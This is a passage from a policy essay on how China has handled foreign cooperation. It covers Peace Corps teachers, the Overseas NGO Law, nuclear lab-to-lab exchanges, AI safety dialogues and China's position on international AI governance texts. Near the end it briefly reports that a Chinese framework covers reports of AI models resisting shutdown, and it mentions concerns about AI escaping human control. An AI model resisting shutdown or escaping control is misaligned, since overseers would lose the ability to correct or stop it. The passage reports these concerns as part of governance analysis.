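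In Hessler's experience, people further from the classroom were more suspicious of the American teachers. His students were thrilled to have them, college administrators were wary but proud, and most opponents worked at the provincial or national level. In 1996 he and another volunteer lectured on the American political system, passed round their absentee ballots for the presidential election and voted in front of the class. College officials complained to the Peace Corps office but took no further action. The lesson was close to the sort the Party feared, but the college kept the teachers because it had a use for them.

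The restrictions eased as officials got used to the programme. By 2011 the Ministry of Education's exchange association was telling American inspectors that it wanted to encourage cultural exchange. The number of volunteers had reached 163, up from 98 three years earlier. The inspectors still assumed that the government monitored the Peace Corps office. Only 33 per cent of volunteers in China joined community or family events with local people several times a week or more, compared with 59 per cent worldwide. The Peace Corps now wanted more rural postings, but Chinese officials, who controlled the choice of sites, kept many volunteers at large urban colleges. In August 2018, officials in Beijing politely refused a request to expand into more remote places.

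Washington ended the programme. Senator Rick Scott of Florida had spent months demanding its closure, and the Peace Corps notified Congress on 16 January 2020. The agency said China had "graduated", meaning it no longer needed the help, which is hard to reconcile with the attempt to expand less than two years earlier. NPR's *Peace Corps to End China Program* (2020) noted in a correction that the agency planned to leave in 2021, but the coronavirus forced it to evacuate the remaining 139 volunteers within weeks. More than 1,300 had served by then.

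Scott complained to Hessler that the volunteers did not promote American values or capitalism. A columnist for the Chinese nationalist website *Guancha* also thought the programme had failed politically. He wrote that the Americans had set out to "raise wolves" and ended up with "a litter of huskies". Beijing had tolerated the volunteers for 27 years partly because their work stayed so modest, which also meant that few hawks in Washington defended them.

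### After the colour revolutions

Between November 2003 and March 2005, mass protests brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, which borders China. In Georgia and Ukraine, the protests followed disputed elections in which groups with Western funding had run exit polls or independent counts that contradicted the official results. The protesters' evidence therefore came from ordinary election assistance.

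The political scientist Titus Chen found that Beijing attributed the colour revolutions to three causes: domestic grievances, elections that the opposition could exploit, and Western intervention for strategic gain. Beijing responded by tightening control over critical media, political activism, civil rights work and exchanges between Chinese and Western civic groups. Jeanne Wilson's *Colour Revolutions* (2009), which compares Russian and Chinese reactions, also found that Chinese analysts paid more attention than Russian ones to the fallen governments' own failings. If the Chinese analysts were right, a government whose citizens had few grievances could survive foreign meddling. But reducing discontent is expensive and takes longer than restricting foreign grants.

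Until then Beijing had been fairly open to foreign advice on politically sensitive subjects. It allowed the International Republican Institute, a democracy-promotion group funded largely by the US government, to observe village elections from 1994, and the Carter Center, founded by former president Jimmy Carter, from 1997. Legal assistance grew at the same time. American officials introduced Paul Gewirtz, a Yale law professor on leave to run a presidential initiative on the rule of law in China, at a briefing during Clinton's 1998 visit. The Peace Corps published the transcript.

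Gewirtz later led a Yale centre that worked with Chinese judges and officials on legal reform. Yale Law School also gave money to the Open Constitution Initiative, which Xu Zhiyong, Teng Biao and other Beijing lawyers had founded in 2003 to take on rights cases. In July 2009 the tax authorities fined the group 1.42 million yuan over unpaid tax on the Yale grants. The city government then closed its research centre, and police detained Xu for more than three weeks.

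Yale's work with official institutions continued. Beijing seems to have kept the legal assistance that passed through its own courts and ministries while closing the Open Constitution Initiative, an independent group that Yale also funded. But the foreign money may have been only a pretext. The authorities could have closed the group because it had helped parents whose babies had drunk contaminated milk, or because it had published a report that partly blamed government policy for unrest in Tibet.

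Other groups soon found it harder to receive foreign money. From March 2010, China's currency regulator required Chinese non-profit groups to produce a notarized agreement for each foreign donation. The rule applied even to politically harmless charities, but officials could enforce it more strictly against groups they disliked.

### A circular and a film

Xi Jinping became general secretary of the Party in November 2012. In April 2013 the Party's General Office issued a confidential circular that became known as Document No. 9. It lists seven "false" ideological trends, the first of which is constitutional democracy. Document No. 9 also attacks civil society, meaning organized groups outside the Party's control, and accuses Western embassies, media and non-governmental organizations (NGOs) of cultivating opponents of the government.

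A US-based Chinese magazine published the leaked text that September. In *Document 9* (2013), ChinaFile's editors were confident that the text was authentic but could not tell whether it represented the central leadership or one faction. Dingding Chen and Kinzelbach's study of outside pressure for democracy in China cites reports that the central leadership had approved it. The case for authenticity grew stronger in April 2015, when a court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years in prison for sending abroad a secret document that her lawyers identified as Document No. 9. In *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023), ChinaFile's editors no longer treated the circular as possibly one faction's view and said it had set the tone of Xi's rule. It is reasonable to treat it as Party policy.

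The film *Silent Contest* is much less authoritative. It appeared online in October 2013, runs for about 90 minutes and accuses the United States of trying to bring down the Party as it had supposedly brought down the Soviet Union. According to Goldkorn, *Silent Contest* includes military exchanges, consular work, NGOs and Christianity among the American methods, and attacks the Ford Foundation by name. Ford, a private American foundation, had run an office in Beijing since 1988 and funded a good deal of legal and social research. The film therefore treats contact itself as a weapon, whatever the foreigners involved say about their aims. If the whole leadership believed this, careful language from Western partners would be useless.

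The film *Silent Contest* probably did not represent the Chinese leadership's position. Accounts agree that the army's National Defence University helped make it, but they differ on which military department worked with the university. According to Huang's *'Silent Contest' silenced* (2013), the Party-owned *Global Times* wrote only that the university had "allegedly" produced the film. It soon disappeared from Chinese websites. The Diplomat's *Does China Want a Cold War* (2013) said it was hard to tell how many people in the army and the Party shared the film's views. Eight months later the Chinese navy sent ships to RIMPAC, a large naval exercise that the United States leads in the Pacific. The leadership was evidently willing to continue the exchanges that the film's makers had condemned.

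### The Overseas NGO Law

MERICS (2016), a German research institute on China, connected both texts with a harder line towards foreign organizations. That line became law on 28 April 2016. Two months earlier, the Party journal *Qiushi* had published Zhou's *We Must Be on High Alert and Keep on Guard* (2016), which described colour revolutions as non-violent coups directed by the United States.

The Law on the Management of Overseas NGOs' Activities in Mainland China took effect on 1 January 2017. It moved responsibility for foreign foundations from the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which regulates charities, to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. A foreign group that wants an office must find a Chinese sponsor, usually a government department, from an official list and then register with the police. A group without an office can run a temporary activity for up to a year,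 but only with an approved type of Chinese partner, and the partner normally has to notify the police at least 15 days in advance.

The law allows work in fields such as education, health, science, environmental protection and disaster relief. It bars foreign NGOs from endangering national security or unity and from conducting or funding "political activities", which it does not define. Police can question staff, inspect offices and copy documents, and they can detain people for up to 15 days for serious violations. Chinese groups may not take money from a foreign NGO that has neither registered nor filed notice of a temporary activity, so foreign donors cannot easily avoid the system by working through local partners.

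Finding a sponsor is probably the greatest obstacle for a group working on sensitive subjects. An official who agrees to sponsor a foreign charity gains little and may have to answer for its conduct. Before agreeing, he would naturally check what its leaders have said in public. A sentence about making China more democratic could lead him to refuse, without any decision by China's leadership and without anyone telling the applicant why. If open statements of political hope do reduce cooperation, the effect would be easiest to miss at this stage.

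### Who could stay

The police register listed about 300 representative offices at the end of 2017 and just over 500 at the end of 2019. Trade and industry associations accounted for nearly half. Most of the others worked in fields such as education, health, poverty relief and the environment. The Gates Foundation, Save the Children and the conservation group WWF all registered in the first year. Few offices, if any, gave human rights as their main field.

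These figures show which work the authorities accepted, but they are a poor measure of what the law ended. Chinese officials had earlier estimated that about 7,000 foreign NGOs were active in the country, but that included groups that came for a single project, so the difference between the estimate and these figures does not mean that thousands left. Many rights groups had never registered. They operated informally or as companies, so their disappearance would not appear in any official series.

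Individual cases suggest that legal and rights work did shrink, and that it began to shrink before the law took effect. In January 2016 police detained Peter Dahlin, a Swede whose organization in Beijing trained and supported rights lawyers, and deported him after a televised confession. Within weeks the authorities ordered a women's legal aid centre to close. It was run by Guo Jianmei, a well-known lawyer whose work had received Ford Foundation money.

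The American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, began running legal programmes in China in 1998. In January 2015 an employee emailed Teng Biao, of the Open Constitution Initiative, to say that the association was withdrawing its offer to publish his book because it feared upsetting the Chinese government and endangering its work in China. When *Foreign Policy* published the email in April 2016, the association replied that the employee was mistaken and that it had expected poor sales. The association closed its Beijing office at the end of 2016, even though, if the employee was right, it had distanced itself from a critic to protect its access.

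The Ford Foundation fared better. It registered in 2017, although it had been accused of subversion in a military film. Its sponsor was the Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries, which is part of the state's diplomatic network. Ford had worked with Chinese universities and ministries for decades, and it could offer a sponsor projects on poverty and development. It also adapted its programme to the new system, so its registration does not show that its earlier grants to independent legal groups would still have been acceptable.

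Groups that openly promote democracy generally fared worse than those that do not. The National Endowment for Democracy, which distributes US government money to political groups abroad, has no registered office in mainland China. In December 2019 Beijing announced sanctions on it, the International Republican Institute and three other American organizations, accusing them of supporting the protests in Hong Kong. But these organizations also fund or support activists, in line with their stated aims, and Beijing would have objected to the grants even if the mission statements had mentioned only good government.

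A cleaner test would compare two organizations doing the same harmless work, only one of which talked openly about political change. The closest example is the Peace Corps, which American politicians described in 1989 as a means of changing China and which went on to teach there for 27 years. Some of the lawyers' groups are close to the opposite case, because they described their work in the dry language of legal reform and still lost their place in China. In both cases, the kind of work and the choice of Chinese partner seem to have mattered more than what Americans said about the work.

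The law also has an exception that affects scientific talks. An early draft would have brought foreign universities under the police system, but they and their Chinese partners objected. Article 53 of the final law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools, hospitals, and research bodies in natural science and engineering to other state rules, provided the exchanges respect the ban on political activity. A computer science institute visiting a Chinese counterpart would seem to qualify. A foreign think tank that works on AI policy would probably need a sponsor or a Chinese partner willing to notify the police, even to discuss the same accidents with the same people.

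## Nuclear scientists in the 1990s and AI experts since 2019

American politicians openly hoped that Peace Corps volunteers would help to change China. American scientists met Chinese weapons designers in the 1980s and 1990s, and AI experts have met Chinese counterparts since 2019, to talk about nuclear war, stolen plutonium and accidents with AI. Neither group said it wanted to change China. If Beijing limits cooperation because foreigners say they want to transform its political system, one would expect it to have let these exchanges cover more subjects or last longer than the Peace Corps program.

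Politics occasionally came up even here. In October 1981 Louis Rosen, who ran a large particle accelerator at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, met Vice Premier Fang Yi in China. Fang asked how China could catch up in science. Rosen advised sending hundreds of its brightest young scientists abroad for at least a year, partly to understand the "social and political environment" in which science prospers. The Party feared that foreign study would do something close to this, but Fang asked whether Los Alamos would take some of the scientists, and it did. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker 2026) retells the story from Rosen's recollections. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, so he is well informed, but he is not neutral, since he thinks Washington was wrong to cut the exchanges off.

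### Talks and visits

In 1988, the US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, began regular talks on arms control with Chinese scientists. Its Committee on International Security and Arms Control met the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, which included scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. These were track two talks, meaning that the experts did not formally represent their governments and could not commit them to anything. They met in private to discuss nuclear strategy, the spread of nuclear weapons and a ban on nuclear tests, but could not discuss classified information.

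Their most tangible product was a bilingual glossary of about a thousand nuclear terms, published in 2008. In *Technical Cooperation in U.S*, Pregenzer (2011) suggested that the five recognized nuclear powers build on it.

China's weapons scientists also let Americans see their work. In June 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur, the desert site where China tested its bombs, and several of the weapons institute's other sites. According to Hecker, their hosts knew that only two of them were full-time weapons scientists and that the other three had ties to foreign intelligence analysis. The Tiananmen protests had delayed the visit by a year, but it still took place during the Party's campaign against peaceful evolution, three years before Beijing admitted its first Peace Corps teachers.

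If the Party had worried mainly about secrets, it would have let in the teachers first. It evidently saw less danger in a few foreigners talking to vetted scientists at a remote base than in young Americans meeting students every week. It also had more to gain from the talks, since the institute wanted to learn how American laboratories worked.

### What the laboratories could discuss

In July 1994 the State Department authorized a programme between the three American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and their Chinese counterparts. Nancy Prindle, who managed China programmes at Sandia, described it in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), while it was still running. She wrote that the two sides had jointly set three aims: to develop technology for arms control, to build trust without exposing secrets, and to form lasting professional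 relationships. Government officials supervised the exchanges but did not take part. Each side paid its own costs, so the programme avoided the foreign funding that made Beijing suspicious of Chinese NGOs.

The Chinese wanted a broader programme than they got. When Hecker visited the weapons institute in October 1994, his hosts listed eight possible subjects, including lasers, shock waves and computational physics. The State Department told the laboratories to begin with the only one that dealt with preventing nuclear proliferation and keeping track of nuclear material. Officials from six American agencies oversaw the work, because much of Washington worried about espionage and about Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker had hoped to move on to warhead safety, but the programme never got that far.

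The Chinese institutes set some limits too. In 1996 the Americans proposed jointly recording the tremors from mine explosions in both countries, so that monitors could tell them apart from nuclear tests. The weapons institute said this was outside its work. A second institute, which had run China's nuclear tests, feared that the data would reveal how powerful its past explosions had been. Secrecy fully explains this second refusal, and any nuclear power might have refused for the same reason.

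The main project was a week-long joint demonstration of how to guard nuclear material, held in the summer of 1998 at a civilian institute near Beijing. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, the nuclear material and instruments for measuring it without opening the containers. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer to control entry and display alarms, and accounting software. Together they showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how these parts could work as one system, so that a theft would both set off an alarm and show up in the accounts.

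A smaller event came closer to the spillover that theorists describe. In August 1997 American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how their laboratories help the US government control nuclear exports. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from the weapons institute's main site to attend. Prindle quotes one of its representatives as concluding that the institute needed a similar role in China and that "the government has to listen to us". China issued new nuclear export rules that week, so the workshop cannot have inspired them. But the specialists left with an argument for having more influence over their government's policy, and nothing suggests that Beijing punished them for it.

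### The Cox Report

The programme collapsed a few months after the demonstration. A committee of the US House of Representatives under Christopher Cox had been investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October 1998 it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese source had given the CIA evidence that China held classified details of American warheads, including the W-88, which arms submarine missiles. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. It issued a classified report in January 1999 and published an edited version that May.

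A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed in April that espionage had occurred. It thought China had probably used the information to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones, and it recommended weighing the benefits of scientific contact before cutting it. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a Livermore paper, denied the committee's suggestion that the exchanges had been uncontrolled. Livermore was defending its own conduct, but the six-agency oversight of the exchanges supports its denial.

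The first objection therefore came from Washington and was about theft. Nobody in Beijing had complained that American physicists were spreading democracy. Beijing itself then broke off contact with the laboratories, which Hecker attributes to the Cox Report. The report may not have been the only reason. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, and Beijing suspended several official security dialogues in protest.

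The Chinese side's terms for resuming cooperation show that accusations of theft had offended it. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the weapons institute, told Hecker that a senior US energy official would have to write that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hu explained that the accusations had spread through the Chinese media, and that even friends and relatives of the country's weapons pioneers had come to think of the pioneers as thieves. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw the weapons programme, refused to compromise.

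This is good evidence that American words can prevent cooperation, which is one part of the claim about peaceful evolution. Beijing wanted the benefits yet turned them down for years because of a phrase. But the phrase was about honour, and a promise not to interfere in Chinese politics would not have satisfied Qian.

Civilian work recovered. The two countries held another demonstration in Beijing in 2005 and secured radioactive material near the Olympic venues before the 2008 Games. A January 2011 agreement led to a large nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016. The weapons institute mostly did not take part, and Chinese officials told their scientists not to use the term "lab-to-lab". Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear arms, was still calling for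 the laboratory exchanges to resume. The academies' talks, which had never involved access to laboratories, continued after 1999.

### Did the specialists change their minds?

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Social States* (2008) that taking part in security institutions changed how Chinese officials and specialists thought and behaved. Some accepted new arguments, which he calls persuasion. His best evidence of this is that diplomats who attended a regional security forum in Southeast Asia began defending such forums inside their own government. Others came to care more about how foreign countries judged China, even if their views on security had not changed. Johnston calls this social influence and uses it to explain why China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in September 1996.

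According to Medeiros (2001), the American and Chinese positions looked irreconcilable when test ban negotiations began in 1994. China wanted an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for example, and the two sides disagreed over inspections. Two years later China had given up the exception and signed. Johnston thinks signing was a real sacrifice, because China had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would keep China in an inferior position. He found no sign that anyone had paid Beijing to sign or threatened it. His Chinese sources told him that the country did not want to stay out of a treaty that most of the world supported, including the developing countries it claimed to speak for.

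The main objection is that China signed the test-ban treaty once it had finished the tests it needed. In March 1994 Du Xiangwan, a vice president of the weapons institute, told Hecker that China would certainly sign, but only after a few more explosions. Seven months later the institute tested a bomb at Lop Nur in the same week that its director was hosting the American delegation elsewhere. Hui Zhang's recent history of the programme describes that test as a step towards warheads small enough for several to fit on one missile. China held its last test on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before signing, a timetable that a government concerned only with its arsenal could also have followed.

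That explains the date of the signature better than the decision to sign. China could have kept testing or stayed outside the treaty, as India did, and Hecker believes that a shortage of test data still limits what Chinese designers can build. Concern for its image is a plausible reason for China to have accepted that limit. The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence on timing because it rests partly on what Chinese officials told an American scholar, and they had reason to present their country as responsible.

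Even if Johnston is entirely right, the spillover affected security policy. China gained more arms control specialists, and by 1998 its Foreign Ministry had a new arms control department. The specialists worked for the state and made it better at negotiating. This record contains no evidence that they went on to question one-party rule.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, at a conference at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed talks on AI and national security to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. The first round took place that October. Fu led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings, led the American side. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy counted 14 rounds by June 2026 (introduction to Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, in *Development, Application,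 and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*).

The dialogue's founders wanted to prevent misunderstanding from starting an arms race. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, gave an example in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). If each country believes the other doesn't understand how AI can fail, each expects its rival to rush out unsafe weapons and has a reason to neglect safety too. The two teams therefore exchanged memos early on about how they thought AI systems could go wrong. They also published nothing for the first few years and played war games in which an accident could have been either country's fault.

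The AI experts agreed more readily on questions than on rules. *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, an early account by Gardels, lists the matters that both sides thought any future negotiation must settle, such as which data and targets should be off limits and how to keep human commanders involved so that a fight does not escalate by accident. Later rounds produced glossaries, the first in August 2024. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, said the nuclear powers' joint glossary of 2022 had encouraged them to try.

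A glossary is important here because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so the Chinese terms for "AI safety" and "political security" share that word. An American who proposes a talk on AI safety may mean software accidents, while his counterpart hears a phrase that can also cover censorship and the Party's hold on power.

The organizers suggest that one of their ideas reached Presidents Biden and Xi, who agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue had already discussed this principle and may have helped Chinese officials get used to it. But the United States had adopted it as policy in 2022 and had been urging others to follow, so the two presidents could have reached this agreement without help from Brookings or Tsinghua.

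### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety mainly bring together computer scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent Western researchers, convened the first meeting in England in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. In Beijing the following March, the participants proposed "red lines" for AI. For example, no system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September they called for international plans for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked developers to show that their systems would stay under human control. The statements do not discuss how China is governed.

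*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists these statements among the high-level calls for cooperation. Neither government has adopted the red lines as binding rules. Chinese leaders have spoken about losing control of AI, but they could have picked up that concern from many places, including Chinese scientists who wrote about it before the dialogues began.

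The experts' influence is easier to see in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Fu Ying and Andrew Yao are among its leading figures. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association to years of work by Chinese experts with strong foreign connections, and treats it as a case of ideas about AI safety spreading from abroad. As of mid-2025, the association mainly represented China at international meetings. It did not test Chinese models itself and had not yet produced any substantial safety policy at home.

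Well-connected Chinese citizens had taken up a foreign idea and lobbied their government to act on it, which the Party could easily have treated as peaceful evolution. But the association's leaders say they have official support, and Singer and colleagues find the claim credible. The idea did not threaten the Party, and supporting it let Beijing attend meetings it wanted to join.

### What silence about politics bought

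In the 1990s, Washington kept the laboratory programme narrow against the wishes of the Chinese scientists. The AI talks have covered much more, including weapons, and Chinese participants have even proposed subjects close to domestic politics. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao and colleagues suggest talks on unemployment caused by AI, the distribution of wealth and disinformation. But the talks involve a small group of trusted experts, and a former vice foreign minister led the Chinese side. Because Beijing chooses who takes part, it can be relaxed about what they discuss.

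How long these exchanges lasted had more to do with the access they gave than with their aims. The academies' talks and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have lasted because they gave neither side much to steal and were easy to continue. The laboratory programme had equally modest political aims, but it put Chinese weapons scientists in contact with American weapons laboratories, which made it vulnerable to a spy scandal. Rivalry has strained the AI talks as well. At the Brookings event, Xiao Qian said that they became harder as the United States announced more sanctions. She did not mention anything Americans had said about China's political system.

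China's work with Russian weapons laboratories has been broader and has lasted longer. It began in 1992, just after Russia had abandoned communism, and Hecker found evidence that it continues. The Party feared the same outcome in China, yet Beijing worked with Russia's weapons scientists. Moscow was not trying to export its revolution, which fits the claim about political aims. But the Russians also needed money and would discuss the weapons science that Washington had ruled out, which would explain the difference just as well.

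The American organizers did not openly hope to liberalize China, so none of this shows what would have happened if they had. The closest test is the article by Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which helped sponsor the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. He wrote that information technology could serve "often repressive ends" and that China and the West were sharply divided over core values. He also called for a "partnership of rivals" that would work despite the division, and quoted Fu Ying's contribution to the same magazine. The dialogue continued, which suggests that Beijing could tolerate a sponsor who criticized its system as long as he did not present the talks as a way of changing it, though one article is weak evidence.

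Avoiding politics also did not exempt scientists from Beijing's broader controls. After leaving Los Alamos, Hecker, by then at Stanford University, ran nuclear workshops with the Chinese weapons institute. The workshops at first alternated between California and Beijing. From 2013, the year of Document No. 9 and *Silent Contest*, China severely restricted foreign travel by the Chinese participants. The reason may not have been ideological, since the government was cutting such trips for all officials at the time in a drive against extravagance. The workshops moved to Stanford's centre at Peking University, where they continued for years and brought in young researchers from both countries.

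## International AI texts that China has signed, refused or written

The experts' talks produced statements that no government had to sign. Governments have also negotiated their own AI texts, some of which contain phrases such as "human rights" and "democratic values". If Beijing avoids cooperation that sounds like an attempt to change its political system, it would be likely to refuse texts with such phrases more often than technical ones.

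### Why the values of AI are political in China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) require public chatbots to uphold core socialist values and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The rules do not apply to research or in-house use, so they cover a public chatbot's answer about Taiwan but not a laboratory's study of how to control an unreleased model.

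A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out how companies should test for such content. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, reports that developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least monthly. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. One of the main bodies behind it also helped write a set of sample questions, in which advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. When Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, two recommended none and praised the government's work instead.

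An international agreement on what AI should value would therefore also cover what Chinese citizens may read. Suppose a treaty required chatbots to answer questions about history honestly. A Western engineer might consider that an ordinary safety rule, but China's regulator could not enforce it alongside its existing rules. A rule against helping terrorists make a pathogen would not conflict with them.

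Colville doubts that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. Of the 17 Chinese companies that signed a safety pledge in December 2024, ten had also contributed to the standard, and he infers that they understand safety as putting politics first. But the Party sometimes separates the two meanings. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, points out that a major Party decision of July 2024 listed AI safety alongside food, drugs and biological hazards, and dealt with AI-generated content in a different section.

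### What Beijing wrote

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the first international AI safety summit, in Britain. The Chinese government's *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records that China also circulated the initiative at the United Nations. It remains the most complete short statement of what Beijing wants from international AI rules.

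The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". This comes close to describing peaceful evolution carried out using AI, since "social system" is the Party's usual term for the socialist order it leads. The ministry's Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is more pointed. It objects to using a technological advantage in AI for these purposes, which in 2023 was mainly a reference to the United States. The Chinese version also asks foreign suppliers to accept the jurisdiction of local law, which the English leaves out.

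Many democracies could accept most of that clause, because they have accused China and Russia of using AI for propaganda abroad. But the reference to social systems reflects the Party's own fear.

A second clause opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Despite the mention of ideology, the clause is mostly about access to technology. The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips the day before Xi announced the Initiative, and the next sentence opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The clause is therefore better evidence of rivalry than of a fear of subversion.

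The Initiative also names democracy and freedom among "humanity's common values". Xi has used this list since 2015. It gives Chinese diplomats an alternative to "universal values", which Document No. 9, a 2013 Party circular, condemned as a cover for Western ideas. Democracy and freedom are also among the twelve core socialist values. Beijing can therefore sign a text that praises democracy without conceding anything about elections, as long as nobody else defines the word.

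### From social systems to sovereignty

The clause on social systems reappeared in technical guidance in September 2024, when TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued a framework to carry out the Initiative. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) repeats the wording almost exactly under the heading of "cognitive warfare" and lists "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content can threaten. It also covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI that might try to seize control from humans. A foreign expert could discuss most of the document with a Chinese counterpart without mentioning politics.

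The framework's second version, of September 2025, has more on terrorists' access to weapons knowledge and on loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, still expect binding regulation to put control of political content first. They think the framework is meant mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, not as groundwork for a particular international agreement. They also describe a fear that AI could escape human control and therefore the Party's. If they are right, political security gives Beijing reason to want some safety talks as well as to restrict them.

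TC260 went further in its third framework, in September 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the framework on AI that improves itself and notes that the framework covers reports of models resisting shutdown. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI. It collected these statements because they are encouraging, so its selection is a poor guide to how much of the framework concerns political content.

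China has talked less about social systems and more about sovereignty in its diplomatic texts. Respect for sovereignty is one of the principles in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Beijing released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. At the same event a year later, Xi (2026) said in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* that AI should not undermine "the diversity of world civilizations". He called for shaping AI's values with humanity's common values and warned about losing control of the technology, but he did not mention social systems.

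Five days later the foreign ministry published *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026). It calls for non-interference in internal affairs and for every country's right to choose its own path in AI. It also opposes "small-circle governance", meaning rules made by a few countries for everyone else. Again, the paper contains nothing explicit about social systems.

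Beijing does not appear to have dropped the idea, as it submitted the original Initiative to a UN commission in November 2025 (*Contribution by China*, 2025). The change of emphasis probably has more to do with the audience. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Johanna Costigan argues that Beijing is courting developing countries rather than the West. Sovereignty appeals to many governments that have no interest in defending socialism.

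China's government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), the country's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The summary does not mention ideology.

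The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Indonesia and, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, Brazil. Fudan University (2026) lists later signatories, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another DigiChina contributor, calls the organization a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes it is gaining traction.

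Beijing is evidently willing to discuss the values of AI when it is the host. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists an action plan on ethical AI governance among the conference's main results.

### What China signed and what it declined

| Date | Text and main sponsor | Wording on rights or democracy | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles, adopted under Japan's presidency | "The rule of law, human rights and democratic values" | Accepted |
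| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, the Netherlands and South Korea | International legal obligations; nothing on democracy | Endorsed |
| February 2023, revised in November | Political declaration on military AI, United States | Mainly the laws of war | Did not endorse |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, Britain | Human rights and fundamental freedoms; nothing on democracy | Signed |
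| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on AI for sustainable development, United States | Extensive human rights wording | Co-sponsored |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement at the Seoul AI summit, South Korea and Britain | Mainly safety, innovation and inclusion | Attended but did not sign |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI, opened for signature | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout | Had no part in drafting it; has not signed |
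| September 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, South Korea | Mainly international law and human control | Attended but did not endorse |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement, France and India | AI should be "human rights based" | Signed |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration, India | Little; stresses access to AI and national sovereignty | Endorsed |

China's record does not fit the prediction well. The G20, a group of large economies that includes China, took its AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies and do not include China. China still accepted the phrase "democratic values" in them. In November 2021 it also joined the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in adopting a recommendation on AI ethics. That text has long passages on human rights and opposes using AI for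 mass surveillance or "social scoring", meaning ranking people by their behaviour.

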